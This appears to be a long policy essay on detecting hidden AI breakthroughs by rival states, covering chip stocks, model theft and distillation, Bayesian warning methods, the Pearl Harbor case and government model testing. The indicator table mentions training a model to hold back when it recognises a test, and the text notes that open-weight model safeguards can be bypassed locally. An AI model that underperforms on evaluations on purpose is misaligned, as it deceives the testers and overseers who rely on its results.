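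If such a discovery happened, it might leave almost no visible trace, because a training method is an idea that a small team can keep secret. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) notes that the British codebreaking agency GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography, a way to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and kept it secret for years before the idea appeared in the open literature.

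### Hidden chips

A rival might instead have more chips than anyone thinks. The sixteenfold estimate already counts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. To match the American total, China would need a hidden stock 15 times as large as its known one. If it secretly doubled its known stock, it would still have only an eighth of the American total. Smuggling can therefore help one company a great deal without closing the national gap.

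A government could more realistically get a very large training run by pooling its country's chips to train one model on a scale that none of its companies could manage alone. American companies divide their chips among several competing models and many millions of customers. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how long a country would take to redirect its computing to a national purpose. Pooling would be hard to hide completely, since the companies that gave up chips would have less capacity for their own customers and research.

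How visible a training run is depends mainly on its size. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American company xAI, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. A developer would need about 145,000 of these chips to finish such a run in 100 days. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 200 megawatts. A site of that size needs a major grid connection or its own power station, and satellites can photograph it.

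On the same assumptions, training DeepSeek-V3.2 would have needed only about 1,200 chips and less than 2 megawatts, which an ordinary data centre could supply without attracting attention. So an efficient method would make a rival's training run much easier to hide, as well as reducing the number of chips it needed.

American officials may also learn less from trade records about how much compute a Chinese company has. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's Ascend chips. Those chips are far weaker than Nvidia's newest, but a Chinese company can buy them at home without an export licence or a rental contract in another country.

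### Theft and copying

A rival that stole a model would not have to train one. A model's weights are a set of files, and a rival that copied them could match the developer as soon as it had enough chips to run the model. If the developer had not yet released the model, the rival would also have a better system than any in the public rankings. Most traces of the theft would be in the developer's computer logs, where the developer might miss them.

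A stolen model is only as good as the original, so a rival could not pull ahead by theft alone. To keep up, it would need to improve the model or steal again. If the American government discovered the theft, it would be surprised mainly by how quickly its lead had vanished.

Distillation is slower and easier to notice, because the copier has to send questions to the other company's model. The copying that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 involved about 16 million exchanges, according to ChinaTalk, and a campaign by Alibaba in September involved 151 million. Anthropic believes its newer defences, which include hiding the model's full reasoning, have cut the data copiers obtain by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways round them.

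A model's programming ability is particularly hard to protect from copying. When the model works on a user's code, most of its actions run on the user's computer, so the user can record them even if the model's reasoning is hidden. The user can then test whether the code works and train another model on the successes. An American company that detects the copying learns who is collecting its model's answers, but not how good the resulting model is.

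### New uses of existing models

A rival could also achieve surprise without training anything new, by putting an existing model to an unplanned use. Langan Riekhof and Lin expect such uses to cause the most trouble. Open-weight models offer many opportunities for this. CAISI found that the safeguards on Zhipu's GLM-5.2 allow it to help develop exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 also assisted with offensive cyber operations without refusing. Safeguards matter little to a government, since anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get round them.

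Defenders can download the same models and find out what they can do, but they cannot see the software a rival has built around a model, the secret data it has added or its operators' plans. This preparation would not change any benchmark score or need a large new data centre, so the first sign could be an attack.

How well a rival uses a model may also matter more than how good the model is. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the armed services absorb it. An army that has practised for a year with a model six months behind the best could surprise an army that has the best model but rarely uses it.

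Pruet and colleagues give an example in which a small improvement has a sudden effect. In a military campaign, a move can look attractive until its bad consequences appear several decisions later. If one side's planning system can look only five decisions ahead, it will miss a trap that closes at the sixth, and an opponent whose system looks six ahead can set that trap. The two systems would score almost the same on an index that averages many tests.

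### AI that speeds up research

A breakthrough may be hardest to observe if it comes from a scientific discovery made by AI. Pruet and colleagues list, among the main technical uncertainties, whether AI will make significant discoveries in a data centre "with minimal observability". They think the answer will help determine the conditions for strategic surprise. The Soviet atomic programme left traces in shipments of calcium and in dust from the test, but a government using AI for research might leave only a record of computing time until it began to build something.

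The paper uses submarine detection as an example. Nuclear-armed submarines deter an attack because an enemy cannot find them. If AI sped up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040, while navies would have planned for a decade's. This is a scenario, not a forecast. The paper notes that AI shows promise in the search for better superconductors, which could make detectors more sensitive, but that nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

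AI can also speed up work on AI. Most of that work is programming, so a model that programs well can help build its successor. This would raise the yearly gain in the efficiency calculation. If methods became 30 times as efficient each year, a rival could make up a tenfold gap in about eight months.

The leader can automate its research too, with better models and more chips for experiments. A country that is behind would therefore gain ground only if it automated earlier or more completely, perhaps because the leader was holding back for safety reasons. An outsider might again see a laboratory that used a lot of computing power and released little, but would have trouble telling rapid progress from failed experiments.

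### Is secrecy getting easier?

Much of what outsiders know about Chinese AI comes from the companies themselves. Langan Riekhof and Lin argue that papers, patents and commercial activity provide "ample early warning" of new technologies, and that the hard part is deciding which ones matter. DW reports that Chinese technology firms have released dozens of open-source models. These firms have commercial reasons to want attention. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Giving models away has made them popular worldwide, and a company that stopped would risk losing that audience.

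People also carry information. ChinaTalk lists blog posts and house parties in San Francisco among the ways American ideas reach Chinese laboratories. Less may flow in the other direction. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and that more and more of them are staying there. Those who stay have fewer chances to tell foreign colleagues about their work.

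Several other changes make secrecy easier. Alibaba offers its larger Qwen 4 model only as a paid service and has not published the weights, so outsiders can test its answers but cannot examine the model. Chinese-made chips don't appear in American sales records. The number of people involved may matter most. Pruet and colleagues observe that science has needed many human researchers, which gave rivals some view of each other's progress. If AI does more of the research, fewer people will know about a breakthrough or be able to leak it.

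AI may also help those trying to detect a breakthrough, since the same paper suggests that advanced models could infer secrets from public information. But this would help most with programmes that leave some public trace. The open releases of companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot reveal a lot about those companies but very little about a classified government project.

The evidence that secrecy is hard therefore applies mainly to the existence of a large programme, because it is difficult to conceal the use of hundreds of megawatts of power and tens of thousands of chips, or the sudden absence of well-known researchers. The programme's results are much easier to hide. A government could know where a rival's data centre is, how much electricity it uses and who works there without knowing whether the rival's latest model is ordinary or the best in the world.

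### Would an early lead last long enough to matter?

Leads in AI have usually been short. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Capabilities Index for about a year after March 2023, but Epoch AI finds that the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. Rivals could use, study and imitate these models. A secret model might stay ahead for longer, because competitors would have no outputs to copy and might not know that anything better was possible.

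A rival that used its new model would risk revealing the breakthrough. If a Chinese laboratory found a much more efficient training method, American companies would benefit even more once they learned of it, because they could apply it to far more compute. The laboratory would therefore have reason to keep quiet for as long as possible, but a method it had to keep out of sight would have little commercial value. A government that wanted the method for intelligence or weapons research could more easily wait.

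Whether a few months matter depends on how capability turns into power. According to Pruet and colleagues, if the benefits of AI grow gradually, the country behind loses little by waiting and can catch up. If the benefits arrive abruptly at some threshold, even a small lead could be decisive, and the country behind might be tempted to attack before its rival reached the threshold. The researchers also describe an intermediate possibility, in which AI becomes extraordinarily good at a few things, such as cyber operations.

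Exploiting a lead takes much longer in some fields than in others. In cyber operations, a few months could be enough to find flaws in important systems and install hidden access, which might remain after competitors' models caught up. New submarines, aircraft or power stations take years to build, and other countries can watch the construction. Pat Fitch, a deputy director of the Los Alamos laboratory, told Pruet and colleagues that the country to worry about is one that "goes quiet" while it turns AI into something like working fusion power. Such a country would have to keep its lead for much longer than any developer has kept one since GPT-4, or get enough from the AI in a few months to occupy its engineers for years.

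## How strong must the evidence be before a government acts?

A government watching a rival's AI laboratories will mostly see ambiguous signs, such as a pause in a company's releases. Officials have to decide how much such a sign should change their estimate of the chance of a breakthrough, and then whether the new estimate is high enough to justify acting. Probability theory helps with the first decision, and comparing the consequences of acting and not acting helps with the second, but both calculations need numbers that nobody can supply with confidence for AI.

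### Bayes' rule

The calculation uses four quantities:

- The prior probability is the chance of the event before the new evidence arrives.
- The hit rate is how often the sign appears when the event is happening.
- The false-alarm rate is how often the sign appears when the event is not happening.
- The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. It measures how strongly the sign points to the event.

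Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 2 per cent means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The CIA tested this rule as an aid to warning. *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, by Jack Zlotnick, an analyst who took part, gives the example of foreign troops moving to a border. If this is twice as likely before a war as at other times, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the odds of war double. The analyst judges only that one item, and the arithmetic combines the judgment with the earlier odds. Zlotnick cites psychological research suggesting that people are better at appraising a single piece of evidence than at drawing a conclusion from all of it together. The method also spares analysts from defending their earlier conclusions, since they judge only individual pieces of evidence.

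Here is an example for AI in which every number is invented. Suppose the chance that a rival makes a hidden breakthrough in a given year is 2 per cent. An indicator appears in 80 per cent of years with a breakthrough and 8 per cent of years without one, so its likelihood ratio is 10. Then:

1/49 × 10 = 10/49, which is a probability of 10/59, or about 17 per cent

Suppose that 20 years in every 1,000 contain a breakthrough, and that an indicator appears in 16 of those 20. If it also appears in about 78 of the other 980 years, it produces about five false alarms for each correct warning, because ordinary years are so much more common. Many people expect far fewer false alarms from an indicator that catches 80 per cent of breakthroughs.

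Suppose a second, independent indicator appears, with a likelihood ratio of 5. The odds rise to 50 to 49, or about 50 per cent. But if both indicators come from one source, as when two agencies quote the same informant, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 17 per cent.

Even indicators from separate sources may not be independent. If a government ordered more secrecy, a laboratory might stop publishing and its researchers might stop attending foreign conferences, even without a breakthrough. Analysts who have seen the first sign should therefore expect the second, so the second is weaker evidence of a breakthrough than it would be alone.

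Zlotnick describes how the same problem weakens evidence just when a crisis peaks. A large country threatens a small neighbour for weeks and then moves troops to the border. By then the only plausible alternative to invasion is extreme pressure, which would also involve moving troops. The likelihood ratio of the troop movement is therefore close to 1, and the odds of invasion barely change. In 1973, Israeli analysts believed that Egypt was holding an exercise, so the Egyptian deployments barely changed their estimate of the odds of war.

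### Where to set the alarm

Most signs of a breakthrough are matters of degree, so analysts have to choose the level at which they will raise an alarm. They might, for example, estimate how much of a company's computing power has no visible use, and decide how much is enough to report. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s, describes the tradeoff. Lowering the threshold catches more real breakthroughs but produces more false alarms, and only better evidence can reduce both missed breakthroughs and false alarms.

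The table continues the invented example, again with a 2 per cent chance of a breakthrough each year. The first three rows use the same evidence with different thresholds. In these rows, readings are assumed to follow a bell curve in years with and without a breakthrough, with the average about 2.2 standard deviations higher in breakthrough years. The last row uses better evidence, which increases that difference to 3.3 standard deviations.

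| Alarm threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms for each true one | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 94% | 25% | 13 | 7% |
| Middle | 80% | 8% | 5 | 17% |
| High | 58% | 2% | 1.7 | 37% |
| High, with better evidence | 90% | 2% | 1.1 | 48% |

The more sensitive agency in Betts's paradox has therefore only moved its threshold and is no better at telling years with a real event from ordinary years. *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* reports a small-scale example. People whom the experimenters had made less trusting caught more counterfeit notes but also rejected more genuine ones. They were not clearly better at telling the two apart, although the statistical evidence that their threshold had moved was also weak.

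### When to act

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if the event is real. Without the precaution, the government can expect to lose *L* multiplied by the probability *p*. Acting is worthwhile when *C* is smaller than that, which means:

*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

*L* is the loss that the precaution would actually prevent. If it would prevent only half the damage, only that half counts.

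Two more invented cases have different thresholds. Checking important computer networks for intruders costs $50 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage, so it is worthwhile if the probability of a breakthrough is above 5 per cent. A crash programme costs $40 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage, so it is worthwhile only above 40 per cent. At 17 per cent, the government should check the networks but not start the crash programme. At 50 per cent, it should do both.

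This calculation already includes the cost of false alarms. When the probability of a breakthrough is 17 per cent, the government checks its networks about six times for each real breakthrough, spending about $300 million to save $1 billion. Six crash programmes would cost $240 billion and save $100 billion. Reversible measures have a further advantage because the government recovers part of their cost when the alarm proves false. Waiting may also be sensible if better evidence will arrive soon enough to act on it.

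An action can also change what the rival does. Cynthia Grabo, who spent 30 years as a warning analyst for the US Defense Department, notes in *Warning Intelligence* that a large mobilisation may deter an attack but may also trigger a pre-emptive strike that would not otherwise have come. A government considering such a step therefore has to weigh the chance of causing the disaster it fears, a risk it does not run by checking its own networks.

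Officials who insist on unmistakable evidence in effect require a threat to be close to 100 per cent probable before they act. That makes sense only when the precaution would do nearly as much harm as the loss it would prevent. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, which uses Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War as case studies, calls unambiguous warning an inadequate planning tool.

Grabo also rejects the opposite policy of always reporting the worst case, because an agency that did so would lose all credibility. But she thinks some dangers are so great that governments should act even if the probability is low. She thinks that if the Navy had been told in early December 1941 that there was even a 10 per cent chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor, it would probably have dispersed the fleet.

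### A model of the Pearl Harbor decision

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) tests this reasoning on the ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor. It examines when an analyst in the Navy's War Plans Division should have warned of a strike on Oahu, given the beliefs and evidence of the time.

The first of their model's four parts estimates where the Japanese carriers would strike next and how urgently. The researchers used documents of the period to estimate a 6.2 per cent chance that Oahu was the target. That rose to 9.5 per cent after they accounted for the diplomatic breakdown and the formation of two Japanese task forces. The chance for Manila Bay in the Philippines was 85.5 per cent.

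The second part projects the carriers' movements. It divides the Pacific into triangles with sides of 648 nautical miles and moves the fleet in half-day steps from its last known position in Japan, usually towards its target.

The third part applies Bayes' rule to the radio silence that began on 27 November. Naval intelligence took the silence to mean that the carriers were in port. In the model, the probability of silence is 80 per cent if the carriers were in port or crossing the open ocean, and 50 per cent if they were already near a target. As the silence continued, an imminent attack on Manila became less likely and a long voyage to Hawaii more likely. The model also includes the chance that either of the two American listening stations was not working.

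In the last part, the researchers set the loss from an unwarned attack on Oahu at 1 and the loss from an alert there at 0.00001. They assumed that the fleet needed two days' notice.

The model recommends an alert on 2 December, five days before the attack, even though an attack on Oahu is never likely by its estimates. On 5 December the estimated chance of an attack within four days is about half of one per cent, and on 6 December the estimated chance of one within a week is only 2.5 per cent.

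The recommendation depends heavily on the assumed costs. If an alert costs one hundred-thousandth of the loss, the simple rule would justify acting on almost any chance. At 1 per cent of the loss, it would not have justified an alert even on 5 December. Blum and Paté-Cornell found no record of how American commanders compared these costs, and they admit that only their own "sense of history" supports the figures. The result is therefore better evidence that a small probability can justify a precaution that costs little relative to the loss than that an analyst using this method in 1941 would have raised the alarm.

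The researchers also knew where Japan had attacked. They took their list of Japanese objectives from an Army analysis that did not mention Hawaii. They added Oahu because other reports warned that Japan might act "unpredictably", and in one case they read this as a euphemism for attacking the Pacific Fleet. An analyst in 1941 might have left Oahu out.

The model assumes that war will come eventually, so an alert can be premature but never false. That assumption would fail for AI, because a rival may never make the breakthrough that a government fears. The model also leaves out any loss of credibility, so a hundred needless alerts would add up to only a thousandth of the loss at Pearl Harbor.

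### Do false alarms dull the response?

The quiet spring of 1973 made General Elazar's warnings less persuasive that October, but one case cannot show how large such an effect usually is. Experiments give a better idea. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each day whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer program. Salting cost $1,000 and an untreated freeze cost $5,000, so the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20 per cent.

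The researchers gave different groups advice based on thresholds from 10 to 40 per cent. Even at the best threshold, 64 per cent of the program's recommendations to salt were false alarms, because salting cost so much less than a freeze. Participants made worse decisions when false alarms were most common, which is the cry-wolf effect. They also did worse when false alarms were rarest, because the program then often failed to advise salting when it was worthwhile. A slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. The researchers called the cry-wolf effect significant but moderate in size, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

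Stating the probability of a freeze alongside the advice helped people make better decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* found something similar in a game where players could pay to avoid the risk of a loss. A stated probability was better than a flat recommendation at persuading people to take an unusual precaution, though the flat recommendation was better at persuading them to carry on as usual. The flat recommendation to act suffered more from the cry-wolf effect because it sounded falsely certain. A forecast that gave both a probability and a recommendation kept most of the benefits of each.

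Results from other fields are mixed. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) reports that hazard warnings become less effective over time when many are false alarms, and that agencies can reduce scepticism by being open. In the driving experiments in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warning sounds whether or not the sounds were fairly reliable. The paper also reviews earlier simulator studies, some of which found that false alarms made drivers comply less, while others found little difference.

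People may forgive a false alarm more easily if they think the precaution was reasonable. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* notes that later reviewers judged the 1976–77 evacuation around the La Soufrière volcano justified, although the expected eruption did not follow. Failures to warn, such as before the 2014 eruption of Japan's Mount Ontake, drew lasting criticism. The paper suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do, so that people do not take a quiet week for a failed prediction.

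These participants made many similar decisions and usually found out quickly whether each alarm was true, whereas heads of government receive few strategic warnings and may never learn which were false. In Grabo's example, Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe in the early months of the Second World War. The warnings of each planned date were correct when sources gave them but looked false afterwards, and the French and Dutch failed to alert their forces for the real attack in May 1940. Still, the experiments support a modest change in how agencies write warnings. An agency that reports a 17 per cent chance and recommends a cheap precaution has less to explain if nothing happens than one that announced a breakthrough.

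### Where the numbers run out

The 2 per cent prior in the invented example is the hardest figure to replace with a real one. Forecasters can count how many cold nights end in a freeze, but no comparable record exists for AI breakthroughs by rival states. People disagree about what would qualify, there are few candidates, and a breakthrough that stayed hidden would be missing from the count. With the same indicator, a prior of 0.5 per cent gives a probability of about 5 per cent, while a prior of 10 per cent gives about 53 per cent. The estimate should therefore be a range, and the government should favour precautions that are worthwhile across most of it.

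Hit rates are equally hard to measure, because nobody can check how often an indicator appeared before breakthroughs that nobody has seen. False-alarm rates are somewhat easier to measure, because analysts can count how often an indicator appears in periods that still look ordinary years later.

Testing the whole method on current events is slow because, as Zlotnick points out, tomorrow usually resembles today, so a trial produces many uneventful cases and very few surprises. Tests on past crises are quicker, but the testers already know what happened. *Probabilistic models for warning of national security crises*, the dissertation behind the Pearl Harbor model, concludes that the simpler Bayesian methods analysts had tried since the late 1960s were unsuitable for warning.

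Bayes' rule also cannot help with an event that nobody has considered. If the prior is zero, the odds stay at zero whatever the likelihood ratio. In practice, an unimagined event doesn't even have a prior. Blum and Paté-Cornell acknowledge that their model raises alerts only about crises that its users have imagined. The model also cannot detect whether the users' priors are wrong.

Finally, a rival can fake indicators, as Khrushchev did with his boasts during the missile gap. Suppose the rival in the example fakes the sign in a quarter of the ordinary years when it would not have appeared. The false-alarm rate rises from 8 to 31 per cent, the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to about 2.6, and the probability after an alarm drops from 17 to 5 per cent. Analysts who did not know about the deception would still report 17 per cent.

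A rival can hide real signs, or leak false dates until its target stops responding. Signs that are hard to fake therefore deserve more weight than easily faked ones such as public claims. But analysts may also suspect deception too readily. Zlotnick gives the example of Cuban refugees who reported missile-like objects near Havana in 1962. An analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never do anything as foolish as putting missiles in Cuba would doubt the refugees because of that belief. The belief would then affect the estimate twice, once as the starting odds and again as a reason to discount the evidence.

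## How can governments get earlier warning of a rival's AI progress?

American agencies can now assess a Chinese AI model's capabilities fairly well within weeks of its release, but little of what they publish would help anyone anticipate one. Earlier warning would have to come from traces a developer leaves while building a model, from people in the industry, or from experiments that show what a rival could do with its existing equipment.

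### What American agencies do now

In its public Annual Threat Assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and judged that it aims to displace the United States as world leader by 2030. The agencies had given the same date a year earlier, according to Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US*.

This strategic warning is very general. The pages on AI contain no estimate of how far behind Chinese models are and no list of events that would change the judgement, though classified reports may contain both. A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. The agencies released this one on 18 March, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), and within four months Chinese companies had brought out DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

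Official testing keeps up better with rivals' progress. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to evaluate Chinese models and assess foreign AI. CAISI began that September with DeepSeek and found that its models lagged American ones in performance, cost and security. In November it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model at that point, though still behind the leading American ones.

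The testers have to choose between speed and breadth. CAISI (2026) took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released on 16 June 2026, and nine more to publish its findings. The joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model and four days before Moonshot's promised deadline for publishing the weights, but it covered only cyber operations. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major release, according to a Chinese translation of its report, Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). An assessment that fast would probably have to be even narrower.

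Some members of Congress want the government to have a broader duty to track Chinese AI. IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* reports that Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced the China AI Power Report Act in August 2026. It would require the secretaries of commerce and state to assess China's chips, chip factories, data centres and models every year for three years, and compare them with those of the United States and its partners. A House committee approved its own version 47 to 0 in January. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the next Congress meets in January 2027. Another bill in the same package would let the bureau that runs export controls hire up to 25 specialists from outside the civil service.

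### What to watch for

An indicator is an observable fact that analysts choose in advance because it should change if a feared development is under way. The table lists six possible indicators of a rival's AI progress, each with an innocent explanation and a way the indicator could be faked or hidden.

| Indicator | What it could show | Innocent explanation | How a rival could fake or hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
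| Chip purchases and smuggling | A developer is preparing a larger training run | It needs chips to serve customers, or is stockpiling before new export rules | Buy through front companies or rent abroad; place orders for show |
| Data-centre power | A site is doing a lot of computing day and night | Ordinary cloud services | Split the work among several sites; run useless calculations |
| Hiring and travel of researchers | A state project is gathering specialists | Better pay, visa trouble or new travel rules | Advertise false vacancies; keep sending a few well-known people to conferences |
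| Sudden silence in publication | A laboratory has found something worth hiding | Commercial secrecy or a failed project | Keep publishing minor results; stop publishing as a bluff |
| Procurement notices | An army or ministry is buying AI for a particular job | Routine modernisation | Publish decoy tenders; buy privately |
| Model behaviour on private tests | A model is better or worse than its developer claims | The test settings happen to suit it, or not | Train the model to hold back when it recognises a test; give outsiders a weaker version |

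The best historical case for watching a rival's publications comes from the Soviet Union. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. He was right, but his letter was not the only evidence, because Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research. A halt in publication is weaker evidence now, because AI companies also stop publishing to protect their products.

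Indicators that cost more to fake generally deserve more weight. A false job advertisement costs almost nothing. A rival imitating a training run that draws 200 megawatts for 100 days would have to use 480,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, at a cost of about $34 million at $70 per megawatt-hour, and tie up chips it could have used for real work.

Chip purchases are hard to interpret because the buyer may not be the user. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Changes in the rules can reveal some of this hidden demand. After Washington tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, data centres in Asia had more computing capacity than they could fill, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's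 Hardware. This suggests that Chinese companies had been renting much of that capacity, unless the owners had simply built too much.

Indicators also go out of date, as aircraft deliveries did in Israel before the 1973 war. Analysts could guard against this by recording the assumption that makes each indicator informative. For data-centre power, the assumption is that leading models need very large training runs. If a small run produces a leading model, analysts should stop treating the absence of large sites as reassuring.

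### Comparing American and Chinese models

Regular testing has the best evidence behind it of any method here. CAISI's estimates of ability and question difficulty come from fitting this formula to the test results:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(ability − difficulty))

It then rescales the abilities so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In April 2026 CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 has an even chance of solving. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on one science test to check that a bad setup had not handicapped V4.

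Two institutes reached nearly the same result for GLM-5.2. CAISI found that the model's cyber ability matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute found the same match on 70 narrow cyber tasks, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*. In a simulated attack on a whole network, however, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. Because the institutes work together, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they worked independently, but it still makes a large error unlikely.

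Repeated tests also show a trend. The British institute put the lag of open models at six to ten months at the start of 2025 and later at four to seven, The Decoder reports. A single ranking is much less informative. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 but had dropped to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

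K3 still took Silicon Valley by surprise, although CAISI had been testing Chinese models for ten months. The tests were more useful for limiting the alarm afterwards. When UK AISI and CAISI asked K3 to exploit 41 known software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so in about 20 cases. In a simulated network attack with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Officials had no comparable results when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, because CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek came eight months later.

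Testers also depend on the developer's cooperation more than the results suggest. They could run V4 on their own rented chips because its weights were public. But K3's weights were not yet available, and Moonshot's hosting of the model limited them to a selection of tests. A company that never publishes its weights can see what testers ask and decide which version of the model they test.

A stable lag can be misleading too. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China reported that nobody should still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind, particularly in cyber operations. Their example is Zhipu's newest open-weight model. In September an American developer reported that the model could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months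 earlier.

Five months is within the range that the British institute had already measured, so the example does not show that China was catching up faster. The lag mattered more this time because of the capability involved. A five-month delay matters little for essay-writing, but here it meant that a tool one company had withheld from the public was soon free to download. Officials can therefore use the measured lag as a warning. When an American laboratory withholds a model as dangerous, they can start preparing for a Chinese model with similar abilities, which they can expect in roughly four to seven months.

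### Asking the people who know

The main argument for easier contact between intelligence analysts and industry is that R1 surprised officials, while Stanford researchers took it calmly. The Cipher Brief attributes the distance between analysts and industry to "self-imposed and outdated" rules. It proposes loosening them and expanding the Director of National Intelligence's existing office for economic security and emerging technology into a Techno-Economic Intelligence Center. The centre would produce its own analysis, plan collection and deal with companies. Under the proposal, the National Intelligence Council would also publish a yearly assessment of the most important technologies, drawing on private experts at home and in allied countries.

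Like many reorganisations, the proposed centre may achieve little if it cannot direct what other agencies collect, as happened with George Tenet's declaration of war on al-Qaeda. The Cipher Brief also recommends more security clearances for Commerce Department staff. This is a smaller change with a clearer purpose, because the people who write export rules could then tell intelligence agencies what information they need.

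The evidence for closer contact is anecdotal and mixed. OpenAI's 2024 forecast to officials was right about how long its lead would last but wrong about who would end it. Companies also benefit from alarm about China. Officials could reduce this problem by asking several rival companies, and academics with no commercial stake, the same precise question, such as the chance that a Chinese model will match a named American one within six months. After a few years, officials would know whose forecasts to trust.

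AI companies can also give governments evidence that no agency could easily collect itself, because they see the fraudulent accounts that competitors use to copy their models. A large copying campaign shows which abilities a rival wants but lacks. According to The Korea Times, on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US government's cybersecurity agency publicly accused Chinese developers of using such accounts to extract capabilities from American models.

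### Working under the rival's constraints

Another proposal is to give a team of scientists the same resources as a rival and see what they can build. The organisers list what the rival has, including its equipment, money, materials and staff, then set a goal and limit the team to what is on the list. If the team succeeds or comes close, the government learns that the rival might too, and roughly what its methods would look like from outside.

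The exercise for scarce chips could have begun in 2023, when Nvidia was selling China the H800, which calculates about as fast as the H100 but passes data between chips at about half the speed. A team with 2,048 H800s, or with H100s slowed to match, could have tried to train a model as good as GPT-4. It would soon have found that the chips sat idle much of the time until data arrived from other chips. The obvious responses are to do less calculation for each piece of text, store numbers less precisely to reduce the data moved, and limit how many machines each piece of text is sent to. DeepSeek used all three in V3, and American engineers already knew the general ideas.

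The exercise would have been cheap by government standards. At the chip rental price DeepSeek assumed, ten full attempts would have cost about $56 million, plus salaries and smaller experiments. Even if the team had not matched V3, training a good model with a quarter of the usual computing time would have given officials a reason to doubt that export controls kept China years behind.

The best precedent is the Nth Country Experiment. Between 1964 and 1967, the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from published information. The laboratory's weapons experts judged their design credible. The experiment showed that keeping bomb designs secret would not hold back a small country for long, though the physicists worked on paper and did not have to obtain nuclear material.

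The organisers would have learned much less from a failure than from a success. A Navy team ordered in early 1941 to drop torpedoes in shallow water might have given up before finding a fin that worked, since the Japanese needed until late October to find one. Its report would then have strengthened the belief that Pearl Harbor was safe. The team may also be given the wrong constraints. If SemiAnalysis was right that DeepSeek had thousands of H100s, a team restricted to H800s would have been solving a harder problem than DeepSeek faced. Engineers able to do this work can earn far more in industry, so the government might end up with a weaker team than the rival's.

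Nobody can now test the method fairly on R1, because engineers already know how DeepSeek built it. A better test would use a problem whose answer is still unknown, such as what Chinese developers will achieve with Huawei's Ascend chips by a certain date. A team could work under the chips' limits, record its forecast, and compare it with the models those developers release.

### AI as a warning tool

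Governments could also use AI to look for warning signs. For *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, a study for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and the Alan Turing Institute's security centre in London, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) reviewed existing tools and interviewed officials, academics and companies. They found no AI system that could reliably predict political crises or their consequences.

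The more precise existing forecasting tools are, the less far ahead they can forecast. Models that score a country's risk of instability may cover several years, but their results can be obvious to policymakers, such as that Niger is less stable than Denmark. Models of expected events, such as elections, work over weeks or months. The most specific models forecast where an event will happen, but usually no more than about a week in advance.

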